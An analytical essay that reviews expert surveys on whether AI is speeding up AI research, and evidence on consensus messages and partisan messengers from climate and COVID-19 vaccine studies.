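The panel described the pace of AI progress but did not address whether AI is causing it. Its charts show one index of AI ability rising by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, up from 8.1 before. They also show the length of software task that AI can complete doubling every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with every 6.6 months before. The speed-up may have other causes. The panel points to new training techniques and to models using more computing power when they answer, and it notes that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has risen about fivefold since 2023. It may say more about causes in its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

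A separate group of more than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. These experts reported a high degree of convergence on their core findings, though some questions remained divisive. One finding is that AI systems now match or beat human experts on some tests relevant to making biological weapons. Experts can check that claim against the test scores, but to settle a claim about acceleration they would have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI.

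### Where experts divide

Toner and colleagues found no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off. Much of the dispute is about bottlenecks. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time in an AI research project, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The coding now takes 4% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the team finishes the project about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the figure would be only 1.7. (Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.)

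People who expect an explosion reply that faster progress will soon produce AI that can do the other 60% as well. Some skeptics think research will keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do. Others think progress would level off even if AI took over nearly all of the work, because each further gain would be harder to achieve than the last.

Both camps can explain away evidence against their view. Those who expect fast progress can blame an AI's failure at a task on the software tools around the model, and skeptics can reply to a success by saying the task was unusually easy to specify and check. Toner and colleagues therefore doubt that new data will resolve the disagreement on its own, although the participants did want more data.

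In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 8 people with experience in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events. Each estimated the probability that a two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among the AI experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

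Both groups then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' stayed at about 20%. This is encouraging because it suggests that at least one observable result would bring the two groups together. They remained far apart on the consequences. For every extreme event they considered, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap did not close when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration.

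With 18 participants, these numbers are only suggestive. The measure of progress also counted both better methods and more computing power, so a company could produce a "threefold acceleration" just by buying more chips.

Experts' views may also depend on where they work. In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of the subject, but one academic said that anyone who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Each side has a reason to doubt the other, because people at the companies see systems that outsiders don't, and their employers profit from excitement about AI. If the issue became partisan, each party could find credentialed experts to quote.

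A larger survey found no such divide. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who regularly make forecasts about AI for the Forecasting Research Institute. In the first three rounds, computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the comparison could easily miss a view specific to those companies.

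Statements from a single company can also support opposite headlines. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the company's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains.

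Both statements could be true. If AI research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, AI's help may be keeping progress steady. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without speeding up progress. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using the term more loosely than the company did when it measured its progress in October. A consensus message would be too short to explain all this, and someone who quoted only one statement would mislead people without saying anything false.

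### Questions that the surveys did not ask

Expert surveys mostly measure something close to AI acceleration, but not acceleration itself. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The panel was forecasting what AI will be able to do, not whether it will have sped up research.

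The experts' date also looks too late. While the survey was still open, METR measured a model that could do tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at the 80% standard, close to what the median expert expected for the end of the year. At the 4.6-month doubling time in the UN panel's charts, task length would reach eight hours in a little over six months, and METR's November 2026 measurements suggest that the doubling time has since shortened. The public expects slower progress than the experts do, so accurately reporting the experts' median would move people in the right direction but leave them expecting too little progress.

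An earlier round of the panel, in late 2025, covered AI research and development, and the Forecasting Research Institute designed it to explore the idea of an AI-driven explosion in capabilities. The highlights in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concern a coding test, the hiring of junior staff, company valuations per employee and the construction of data centers. These are reasonable to track, but none measures acceleration. On the coding test, the median expert expected the best AI score to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed.

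The figure that looks most like a climate-style consensus comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), in which 77% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. Someone could cite the survey as evidence that experts are worried or that many of them think the worry is overblown. None of the survey's nine statements was about AI speeding up AI research, and only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied.

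Anyone designing a better survey would have to decide who counts as an expert. Climate scientists study the climate, but most machine-learning researchers don't study the pace of machine-learning research, and one doctoral student told Field and colleagues that most of them probably never think about it. In a survey of the whole field, many answers would be first impressions. A survey of people who study the question would overrepresent those who found it important enough to study. Publishing both results would make sense.

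The table sorts the main candidate claims by how much agreement there is.

| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies use AI in AI research, and use it more as models improve | Widely agreed | Toner and colleagues |
| AI capabilities have not stopped improving quickly | Widely agreed | United Nations |
| AI could one day greatly speed up its own development | Widely agreed, as a possibility | Toner and colleagues; Field and colleagues |
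| AI progress will accelerate and not level off | Divided | Toner and colleagues |
| Progress will run at three times its earlier pace before 2029 | Thought unlikely, with different odds | METR |
| A threefold acceleration would have extreme effects on society | Divided | METR |
| AI has already made AI progress faster than it would otherwise have been | Not asked in these surveys | None |
| AI's help explains more of recent progress than extra chips and staff do | Not asked in these surveys | None |

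The claims near the top are the safest to announce but the least informative about acceleration. An early finding would be about the first claim in the "not asked" group.

### How a forecast became a misleading figure

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its panel gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. This was close to a forecast of AI acceleration, and it was easy to quote.

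The 23% was actually a predicted share of votes. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for what had happened. The critique *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reproduces the question.

A predicted share of votes can be very different from a probability. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is then 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15%, or about 23%. A second expert who sees a 30% chance, but expects those shares to be 70% and 3%, also arrives at about 23%. The published average is compatible with either belief. Some panelists probably answered the simpler question about probability, and at least one later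 said they had.

Panelists also had no option to choose if they expected less progress than the "slow" scenario, in which household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes.

The institute corrected its wording after critics raised the problem. It had asked the question that way so that in 2030 it could count the votes and score everyone's forecast, whereas people might never agree on whether progress had really been rapid. It also said that its main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, which is fair, since this was one question out of 18. But outsiders were most likely to quote this one.

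The 20% in METR's pilot is the median of eight people's probabilities. Readers used to "97% of climate scientists" might also mistake it for the share of experts who expect rapid progress. Forecasts are easy to misread this way even when the survey question is sound. The median doesn't show how much the eight people agreed. All of them could have said 20%, or their answers could have ranged from almost zero to almost certain.

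An accurate count can also mislead. Twenty of the 25 researchers in the interview study named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, which an advocate could shorten to "80% of leading AI researchers". Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, some found through papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal recommendations, and they do not claim a consensus in the field. If a hostile journalist looked up the sample, skeptics would have a good reason to distrust the next number.

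### What partial agreement does to opinion

A survey might find that 60% or 65% of experts think AI is speeding up its own development. Some readers would accept that as a consensus, since people in the study by Landrum and colleagues said, on average, that a consensus requires 62% agreement. But the message might not persuade them. In the gateway belief model, learning the true figure raises belief only among people who had guessed too low. If Americans already think 80% of experts hold this view, an accurate message would lower their estimate. The surveys described here didn't measure the public's estimate.

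A 2026 experiment on nuclear power involved a majority of this size. Researchers asked 1,634 Americans on Mechanical Turk to guess what percentage of one group (scientists, Democrats or Republicans) supports expanding nuclear energy. They then showed participants the real figure and asked them to guess again. The 687 participants asked about scientists learned that 65% were in favor.

People's estimates of scientists' support for nuclear power rose by about 12 points, based on the averages the researchers report. The researchers had predicted that attitudes to nuclear power would improve, but they did not. In their statistical model, the rise in estimates was associated with less favorable views of nuclear power and less trust in science. The researchers suggest that the message may have backfired, perhaps because people dislike learning they were wrong.

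The experiment can't show that, because the researchers measured attitudes only once, after the message, and every participant saw some figure, so there is no untreated comparison group. A person's revision also depends on their first guess. Someone who guesses 30% and then reads 65% will go up by 35 points, while someone who guesses 80% will come down by 15. If people who dislike nuclear power tend to assume that scientists dislike it too, the largest upward revisions will come from people who already viewed it unfavorably. The model would then link upward revisions to unfavorable attitudes even if the message had changed nobody's attitude.

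The same problem affects a second result, which the researchers compare to a backfire effect. People who read a figure about their own party gave lower estimates of its support than the researchers had expected. The reported averages suggest these estimates barely moved overall, while estimates of the other party's support rose by about 7 points. Polls had put support at 60% among Republicans and 39% among Democrats. A Democrat who guessed 50% for their own party and read a figure near 39% would lower their estimate because they believed the figure.

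Participants who were more conservative raised their estimates of scientists' support for nuclear power less than liberals did, the reverse of the usual pattern on climate. Republicans favor nuclear power more than Democrats do, so they may have started with higher guesses and had less to correct. The experiment is an imperfect guide to AI acceleration because the 65% figure came from a 2015 survey that asked scientists in many fields about a policy, whereas acceleration is a factual claim.

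A 2025 meta-analysis combined 43 articles, with about 63,000 participants, on experiments that compared messages disclosing uncertainty with versions that left it out. Disclosing disagreement among experts made attitudes toward the message's subject slightly less favorable (d = −0.12). Admitting gaps in scientific knowledge had no detectable effect on attitudes (d = −0.05) and seemed to make the message or its source slightly more credible (d = 0.09).

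The data are too weak to show that communicators should discuss gaps in the evidence but avoid mentioning disagreements between experts. The margin of error is about 0.13 on the first attitude effect and 0.15 on the second, so the two may not differ. Expressing technical uncertainty, such as by giving a range instead of a single number, also made attitudes less favorable (d = −0.15), though only three studies measured this.

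A lower score is not always a failure. The comparison group read a message that made the science sound more settled. When experts disagree, as they do about AI acceleration, people who learn this and become less convinced are following the evidence. It is unknown whether Democrats and Republicans would become less convinced equally, because the reviewers compared topics, national cultures and lengths of text but not political parties.

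Researchers have begun to test consensus messages about AI, though the messages concern its benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which such messages raised the perceived level of agreement. People who perceived more agreement tended to have more favorable beliefs and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research. The reported effects on support are indirect, so Kahan's objection about cause and effect applies to them too. These effects worked more through hope among people who thought scientists work together well, and more through beliefs among those who didn't.

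A message about AI acceleration would probably not persuade most Americans by giving them hope, because they tend to think AI is moving too fast. It could please people who want the United States to stay ahead of China and alarm people who want AI development to slow down. The message that scientists agree about climate change, by contrast, is bad news for everyone who believes it.

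## Messengers from the audience's own side

A message about scientific agreement works only on people who trust the scientists. In late summer 2021, just 11% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in the scientific community's advice on COVID-19 vaccines, as Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*. The share was 23% for their own doctors and highest, at 40%, for Donald Trump. This suggests having someone they trust more make the same claim.

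### Two reasons to believe a speaker

People may believe a speaker from their own side because the statement goes against the speaker's interest. A Republican senator who says that humans are warming the planet risks angering voters and donors, so people may reason that the senator must have good evidence. They may also believe a speaker because they see the speaker as one of them, whether or not the speaker risks anything by making the statement.

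Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much a speaker's interests should matter:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the endorsement if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

In an invented example, a voter thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true, which is odds of 3 to 7. The voter expects a Democratic senator to endorse it 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false, because Democrats like the claim anyway. The endorsement is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so it raises the odds to 4.5 to 7, or about 39%. The voter expects a Republican senator to endorse the claim 20% of the time if it is true and 2% if it is false. That endorsement is 10 times as likely if the claim is true, so it raises the original 3-to-7 odds to 30 to 7, or about 81%.

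An endorsement can be surprising without being informative. If the Republican senator enjoys defying the party, the chance of an endorsement might be 2% whether the claim is true or false, so the voter should still give the claim a 30% chance of being true. Voters who want to dismiss the endorsement can usually find an explanation like this, such as that the senator is retiring or was never much of a Republican. The same doubt arises when the head of an AI company warns about AI, because the warning also makes the company's product sound powerful.

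Shared identity fits the formula less well. Part of its effect may come from ordinary trust, because people expect fewer lies from someone who shares their values. But a speaker from the audience's own group also shows them that they can accept a claim and still belong. That can change what people say they believe without giving them any new evidence, and it would work just as well for a false claim.

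The two explanations imply different effects on the partisan gap. A Republican's statement against interest should also persuade Democrats and independents who aren't already convinced, because anyone can see the risk the speaker is taking. Shared identity should persuade only the speaker's own side, and it might put the other side off. Most experiments use speakers who have both advantages, so the best available clue to which one persuades people is how those outside the speaker's group react.

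### Republican politicians on climate change

An experiment published in 2018 came close to changing only the speaker. Researchers showed 1,338 people on Mechanical Turk an article in which James Inhofe, a Republican senator, dismissed the evidence for human-caused climate change. One group read nothing else. The others also read a correction, which the researchers attributed to scientists, to Democratic politicians or to Republican politicians. The wording was otherwise nearly identical, and each version ended with the same quotation about deferring to the experts. (In an earlier pilot study, the researchers had credited that quotation to Chris Christie, a Republican governor.)

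The Republican correction was most likely to persuade people to acknowledge and agree with the scientific consensus. The size of the effect depended on the reader's party, and the researchers concluded that publicizing Republicans who make such corrections could narrow the partisan gap. But only 20% of the participants were Republicans, or fewer than 70 for each version. The researchers also removed everyone who failed a question about the article, so the results apply to people who had read it with some care.

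The pilot study, with 969 participants, shows how the gap could narrow. The table compares each correction with the article alone, on 10-point scales.

| Belief | Source of the correction | Effect on Republicans | Effect on Democrats | Depolarizing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change exists | Scientists | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Climate change exists | Democrats | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Climate change exists | Republicans | +1.2 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
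| Human activity affects the climate | Scientists | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Human activity affects the climate | Democrats | 0.0 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Human activity affects the climate | Republicans | +0.8 | −0.4 | +1.2 |

The Republican correction narrowed both gaps the most, from 2.3 points to 1.3 on whether climate change exists and from 2.9 to 1.7 on human influence. These changes are large compared with any that consensus messages have achieved. But each has a margin of error of about one point, and the pilot can't show that Republicans responded better to Republican politicians than to scientists. The pilot also used real quotations, which differed between sources, so the researchers rewrote the corrections for the main study.

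About a third of the narrowing in the partisan gap on human influence came from Democrats becoming less convinced after reading that Republicans accepted the science. This drop may be due to chance, and Democrats reacted the same way to a correction from their own party. If the drop is real, it doesn't fit the idea that people treat a statement against interest as strong evidence. It also shows how a message can narrow the gap partly by moving some people away from the truth.

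### Advertisements in two congressional districts

The best-known field test of these messengers is *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising*, by Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (2021). According to The Journalist's Resource, they ran online video ads for a month in the summer of 2019 in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. They randomly chose which ZIP codes received the ads. Afterward they surveyed 1,600 people, half in ZIP codes with ads and half in ZIP codes without. People in the first group received about seven videos each.

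The videos featured Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general; Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman from South Carolina; and Jerry Taylor, a Republican who ran a centrist think tank. Keys talked about military bases at risk from rising seas. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*, Inglis argued that climate solutions don't require bigger government. An advertising company aimed the videos at conservatives who were neither alarmed about climate change nor dismissive of it, and Goldberg told Grist that people in the middle are easier to persuade.

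Republicans in the ZIP codes with ads were more likely to say that global warming is real (40% against 33%), that humans cause it (29% against 19%) and that it will harm future generations (41% against 25%). The importance conservatives gave the issue also rose by 11 points. These are big effects for online ads. But with about 270 Republicans in each group, the margin of error on each of the first three differences is at least 7 or 8 points, and probably more because the researchers randomized whole ZIP codes and neighbors tend to think alike.

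Democrats moved as well, although the campaign wasn't designed for them. In the ZIP codes with ads, 93% said global warming is real, compared with 87% elsewhere, and 85% said humans cause it, compared with 76%. The partisan gap therefore hardly changed, falling from 54 points to 53 on the first question and from 57 to 56 on the second, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The ads seem to have persuaded Republicans, but there is no real evidence that they reduced polarization.

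Shared identity doesn't easily explain why Democrats would respond to a Republican congressman and a general. Democrats may have taken it as evidence that the speakers were willing to break with their own side, or the videos may simply have been good. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because no participants saw an ordinary environmental campaigner make the same arguments. The speakers also chose arguments that suited conservatives, so the effect of the messenger can't be separated from the effect of the framing.

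Goldberg and colleagues did not measure how long the effects lasted. They chose politically mixed districts partly because people there hear their views challenged more often, so the results may not hold in heavily Republican places.

### Practitioners and professors

In an undergraduate thesis, *The Conservative Case for Climate Change Belief*, Brown (2020) kept the arguments the same and changed the speaker's job. Brown surveyed about 7,000 people on Mechanical Turk and invited those who denied that human activities are changing the climate. Of the 414 who took part, most read a short script for a television commercial about immigration, national security or climate science, while a control group read nothing. Half of the scripts named a professor in the relevant field as the speaker, and the other half named a border patrol agent, a soldier or a high school science teacher.

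Readers of the practitioners' scripts were more concerned about climate change than readers of the professors' scripts, thought it more severe, and were more convinced that the climate is changing. Each difference was about 0.7 or 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10, an effect size between 0.2 and 0.25. Every participant had rejected the claim that humans are the cause, and on that claim the difference was only 0.3 points and not statistically significant. But the margin of error was about 0.7 points, so the effect could be as large as the others or absent.

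On whether the climate is changing, the teacher beat the professor of climatology by 1.5 points, while the soldier and the border agent beat their professors by 0.4 and 0.2. If shared identity explained these gaps, the soldier and the border agent should have had the largest ones, since Brown chose those professions because conservatives respect them. The groups were small, so this pattern may not hold up. Still, practitioners' apparent appeal may partly reflect distrust of professors. On the same question, people who read a professor's script also scored about half a point lower than people who read nothing.

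The thesis is suggestive at best. Three results barely passed the usual threshold for significance, and at least one printed test statistic must be wrong. The study included only skeptics, so it can't show whether practitioners would narrow the gap between the parties.

### Trump's endorsement of COVID-19 vaccines

Trump's support for COVID-19 vaccines was counter-stereotypical, since many of his supporters distrusted them. But his administration had run Operation Warp Speed, the program to develop them, so he had reason to call it a success. A rational voter would have expected him to praise the vaccines whether or not they were any good, and so would have treated his praise as weak evidence. If his endorsement persuaded people, shared identity was probably the main reason.

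The early survey experiments were encouraging. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) studied 387 unvaccinated people who had voted for Trump. Some watched a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, and others watched a public health expert present facts. When asked whether they intended to get vaccinated, those who watched Trump had a ratio of yes to no answers 85% higher than the control group's. For example, if the control group had 20 yeses for every 50 noes, the Trump group would have 37 for every 50.

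A second experiment, reported in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* by Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021), also found that a message from Trump made Republicans more willing to get vaccinated. Both experiments used convenience samples and measured what people intended to do. Larsen, Hetherington and colleagues (2022) cite the second experiment in *Counter-stereotypical Messaging and Partisan Cues*, a working paper on the advertising trial described below.

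Larsen and colleagues went on to measure actual vaccinations. They edited news clips of Trump recommending the vaccine, mostly from Fox stations, into a 27-second ad. They took 2,168 counties where less than half the population was vaccinated and randomly chose half to receive the ad. In the second half of October 2021, they spent just under $100,000 to show it on YouTube 11.6 million times to about 6 million people. Google's software placed it more often on the Fox News channel than on any other.

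Larsen and colleagues estimate that the campaign produced 103 extra first doses in the average treated county, or about 104,000 in total, at roughly $1 each. By comparison, an earlier trial in Sweden that paid people to get vaccinated spent about $24 for each extra vaccination.

The estimate is very uncertain, as the researchers repeatedly say. The one-tailed P value is 0.097, which means that if the ad did nothing, chance would still produce an increase this large about one time in ten. A one-tailed test doesn't account for the possibility that the ad discouraged vaccination. The researchers argue they had no reason to expect this, but a conventional two-tailed test would double the P value to about 0.19. The 95% range runs from about 50 fewer vaccinations per county to about 260 more. When the researchers measured vaccination rates and gave larger counties more weight, the result was no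 longer significant even by their more lenient standard.

The estimate also depends on an adjustment that was not in the researchers' preregistered analysis plan. They disclose in the working paper that without it, the campaign appears to have added only 9.8 vaccinations per county, rather than 103. After the campaign, they found that larger counties had been adding vaccinations faster whether or not they received the ad, by about 275 for every 10,000 extra residents. The treated counties happened to be about 3,200 people smaller on average, which at that rate would hide about 88 vaccinations per county, nearly the whole difference between the two estimates. The adjustment therefore looks sensible, but it is almost as large as the effect itself, so a modest error in it would change the estimate a great deal.

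The size of the estimate is another reason to suspect that the true effect was smaller. An increase of 104,000 would mean that about one in 60 people who saw the ad got vaccinated because of it, although the average viewer saw it only twice and many viewers must have been vaccinated already. The researchers themselves cite a review of field experiments on political campaigning that found an average persuasive effect of zero.

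The campaign appears to have added about 260 vaccinations per county where Trump had won less than about 70% of the vote, but it had no clear effect where he had won more. This difference is only marginally significant when the researchers count vaccinations, but the evidence for it is stronger when they use the percentage of residents vaccinated. They suggest that people in very conservative places faced more pressure from neighbors who opposed vaccines. Trump himself faced some of this pressure that autumn, when crowds of his strongest supporters booed him for recommending the vaccine.

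The trial used county vaccination totals, which don't identify who got vaccinated, so it didn't directly measure whether the campaign narrowed the partisan gap. At the time, 91% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans were vaccinated, and most of the people left to persuade were Republicans. The campaign raised the vaccinated share of the average treated county by an estimated 0.6 percentage points. Even if every extra dose had gone to a Republican, the 29-point gap between the parties would have shrunk by only about one point.

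The trial also does not show that Trump was the reason for any effect. Larsen and colleagues did not test another advertisement, and they acknowledge that they may simply have made a good one. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* compared different people recommending the vaccine, among unvaccinated Americans in April 2021. The evidence that Trump was especially effective with conservatives was mixed, and he was not clearly better than all the alternatives. The researchers suspected that they had run the study too late, since half of American adults had already been vaccinated and the rest had firmer views.

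### Doctors, clergy and health agencies

Most of these studies covered only people on Trump's side or places where he was popular. His endorsement looks much worse when Democrats are in the sample. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 Americans. In the first experiment, in October 2020, nearly 15,000 people read about a safe and effective vaccine that might soon be available, and the researchers varied who had endorsed it.

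An endorsement from Trump reduced the share who said they would probably get the vaccine by 9 percentage points, although strong Republicans became more willing while Democrats became less so. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no detectable difference between the parties. When Trump and Fauci endorsed the vaccine together, the average drop and the partisan split both disappeared.

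This experiment is probably the closest match to an early finding of AI acceleration. No vaccine was available yet, and people had to judge an unfamiliar claim on someone else's word. A party leader's endorsement gave them a partisan reason to accept or reject it. The timing must have made this worse, since President Trump was up for re-election within weeks and the question mentioned fast-track approval.

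The 2020 experiment also tested endorsements from people's own physicians, religious or spiritual leaders, pharmacies and health insurers. Baxter-King and colleagues describe Trump's endorsement as uniquely polarizing, so doctors and clergy did not split the parties as he did. But they conclude that endorsements other than Trump's often had no effect or a negative one. The experiment is a weak test of the clergy in particular, because participants read a few words saying that religious leaders had endorsed the vaccine instead of hearing it from a pastor they had known for years.

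Doctors have a better record when people learn what many of them think. In the Czech experiment, charts of doctors' views raised vaccination by about 4 points, though this tested a consensus message as much as the messenger, in a country with different divisions. In the United States, the share of unvaccinated Republicans with a great deal of confidence in their own doctor's advice fell from 35% in spring 2021 to 23% by late summer, according to Larsen and colleagues. Some of that drop may have occurred because the more trusting Republicans got vaccinated and left the group.

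Baxter-King and colleagues repeated the endorsement test in the spring of 2021 with 7,249 unvaccinated people. None of the eight endorsements clearly helped. President Biden's lowered willingness to get vaccinated by about 10 points and Barack Obama's by about 11, and both Democrats and Republicans reacted badly. The researchers had not expected this. They suggest that unvaccinated Democrats may have had weak ties to their party by then, or that people thought something must be wrong with a vaccine that needed famous endorsers.

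Fauci had lost his advantage too, and his endorsement now had a slightly negative effect, too small to distinguish from zero. He may have lost his reputation for neutrality because Trump had been attacking him since losing the election. But most people who would listen to Fauci had been vaccinated by then and were no longer in the sample, so the two experiments can't show how far his reputation fell.

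Citing the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had a small effect on opinions about masks that was similar in both parties. In June 2021, Baxter-King and colleagues asked more than 30,000 people when the public should wear masks. For half of them, one answer began with "Following CDC recommendations", which raised the share choosing it from about 24% to 30%. In a second experiment that September, after the agency had changed its advice, citing the CDC raised the share choosing the new recommendation by 1.5 points. Both experiments were large enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points between the parties' reactions.

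Some people may have chosen the labeled answer because it looked like the correct one. Even so, this is unusually strong evidence that an official source can persuade both parties about equally, at a time when Republicans had grown suspicious of health officials. The partisan gap stayed about the same. When the parties still roughly agree on a claim, keeping the gap from widening may be a better goal than narrowing it.

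### When prominent advocates put the other side off

Democrats' support for climate action may have put Republicans off it, much as Trump's support for a vaccine may put Democrats off. Bob Inglis told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that when he entered Congress he knew only that Al Gore was for climate action, and "that was the end of the inquiry for me". Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that many Republicans came to doubt climate science in this way.

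Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate skepticism from 2001 to 2014 and a yearly one going back to 1986. They used software to track party cues in news coverage over the same periods. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans. In Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, they say there is little evidence that the misinformation campaign by industry and conservative groups, the usual explanation for climate skepticism, reached the public directly.

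According to Big Think, their data suggest that Democratic statements supporting climate science increased before Republican skepticism rose, and that changes in opinion did not predict changes in the statements. Democrats were therefore not just responding to the polls. Something else could still have driven both the statements and the skepticism. When Congress takes up a climate bill, Democrats make speeches, companies buy advertising and conservative radio hosts attack the bill, all within a few months. Researchers studying news coverage might attribute the radio hosts' effect to the speeches.

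Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment in which about 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk read a statement of the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Democrat or a Republican. Big Think reports that cues made some participants more skeptical, which supports the idea that they can backfire. But in the 2015 pilot study, a correction from Democratic politicians barely changed Republicans' views, while a correction from scientists made them more convinced that climate change exists. Biden's vaccine endorsement made Republicans less willing to get vaccinated, but the experiment could not show that it affected them more than Democrats. On this evidence, Democratic politicians are poor messengers for Republicans, but it's less certain that they usually do harm.

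Bayes' rule can more easily account for a messenger who has no effect than for one who lowers belief in a claim. If a Republican gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and thinks Democrats would endorse it whether or not it was true, their endorsement should leave that estimate at 30%. For the estimate to fall, the Republican must think Democrats are more likely to endorse the claim when it is false, or must be reacting to it as a sign of which side a person is on. This second response, factional coding, doesn't require any reasoning about the evidence.

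*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) supports the claim that conservatives doubt climate change largely because of what political leaders and commentators say. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it was unrelated to their doubts about evolution. People who reject evolution presumably learn to elsewhere, such as in church. The comparison doesn't show whether conservatives were following Republicans or reacting against Democrats, since people who follow the news hear both.

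George Marshall, who founded the communication group Climate Outreach, agrees that the usual story needs challenging but thinks Merkley and Stecula oversimplify. In the *Debate*, he argues that oil companies and libertarian think tanks prepared the ground for denial by supplying its arguments. In Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*, he adds that attitudes also come from people's biases, experience and group identity. His first point seems right and is compatible with theirs. Republican politicians may have learned their arguments from the think tanks and passed them on to voters who had no direct contact with those groups.

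Evidence is most at risk of becoming partisan when one party does most of the talking. The blog post *How Do We De-Polarize?*, from The Glittering Eye, quotes what appears to be the researchers' summary of their findings. According to that summary, as politicians became more common in climate coverage, messages from Democrats outnumbered those from Republicans and consistently favored climate action. Readers could therefore associate the science with Democrats without understanding it.

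### Why these messengers are hard to find and keep

Many more politicians may accept a claim in private than will defend it in public. In the Georgia and Missouri ads, the only Republican politician had already left Congress, and the general had retired. John Curtis was still a Republican congressman from Utah when he recruited more than 50 colleagues to a Conservative Climate Caucus in 2021. But he told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the word "climate" alone reminded conservatives of Al Gore and the Green New Deal, a Democratic plan for cutting emissions. He also opposed eliminating nearly all fossil fuels. Republicans in Congress seem more willing to discuss the problem when they don't have to accept the Democrats' solution.

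Searching for a rare speaker also weakens the evidence that the speaker provides. Suppose each of 50 Republican senators decides independently whether to endorse the claim, with a 20% chance of doing so if it is true and a 2% chance if it is false, as in the earlier example. If the claim is true, at least one senator will almost certainly endorse it. If it is false, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will. Finding a single supporter after searching all 50 is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A careful voter who hears from that supporter should raise their confidence in the claim from 30% to about 40%, barely higher than after hearing from the Democrat. Ten supporters would be overwhelming evidence, but a campaign that had ten could feature more than one.

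Speakers who break with their side may also stop being useful to the people who recruited them. In 2008, Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, sat beside the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, in an advertisement for a campaign by Al Gore, calling for action on climate change. The Christian Science Monitor's *The love seat* recounts that Gingrich repudiated the ad in 2011. A public retraction may be worse than no endorsement, because it reminds everyone what the party's position is supposed to be. If a speaker holds firm, supporters can decide that he no longer belongs to their side, and he then loses the shared identity that made him persuasive.

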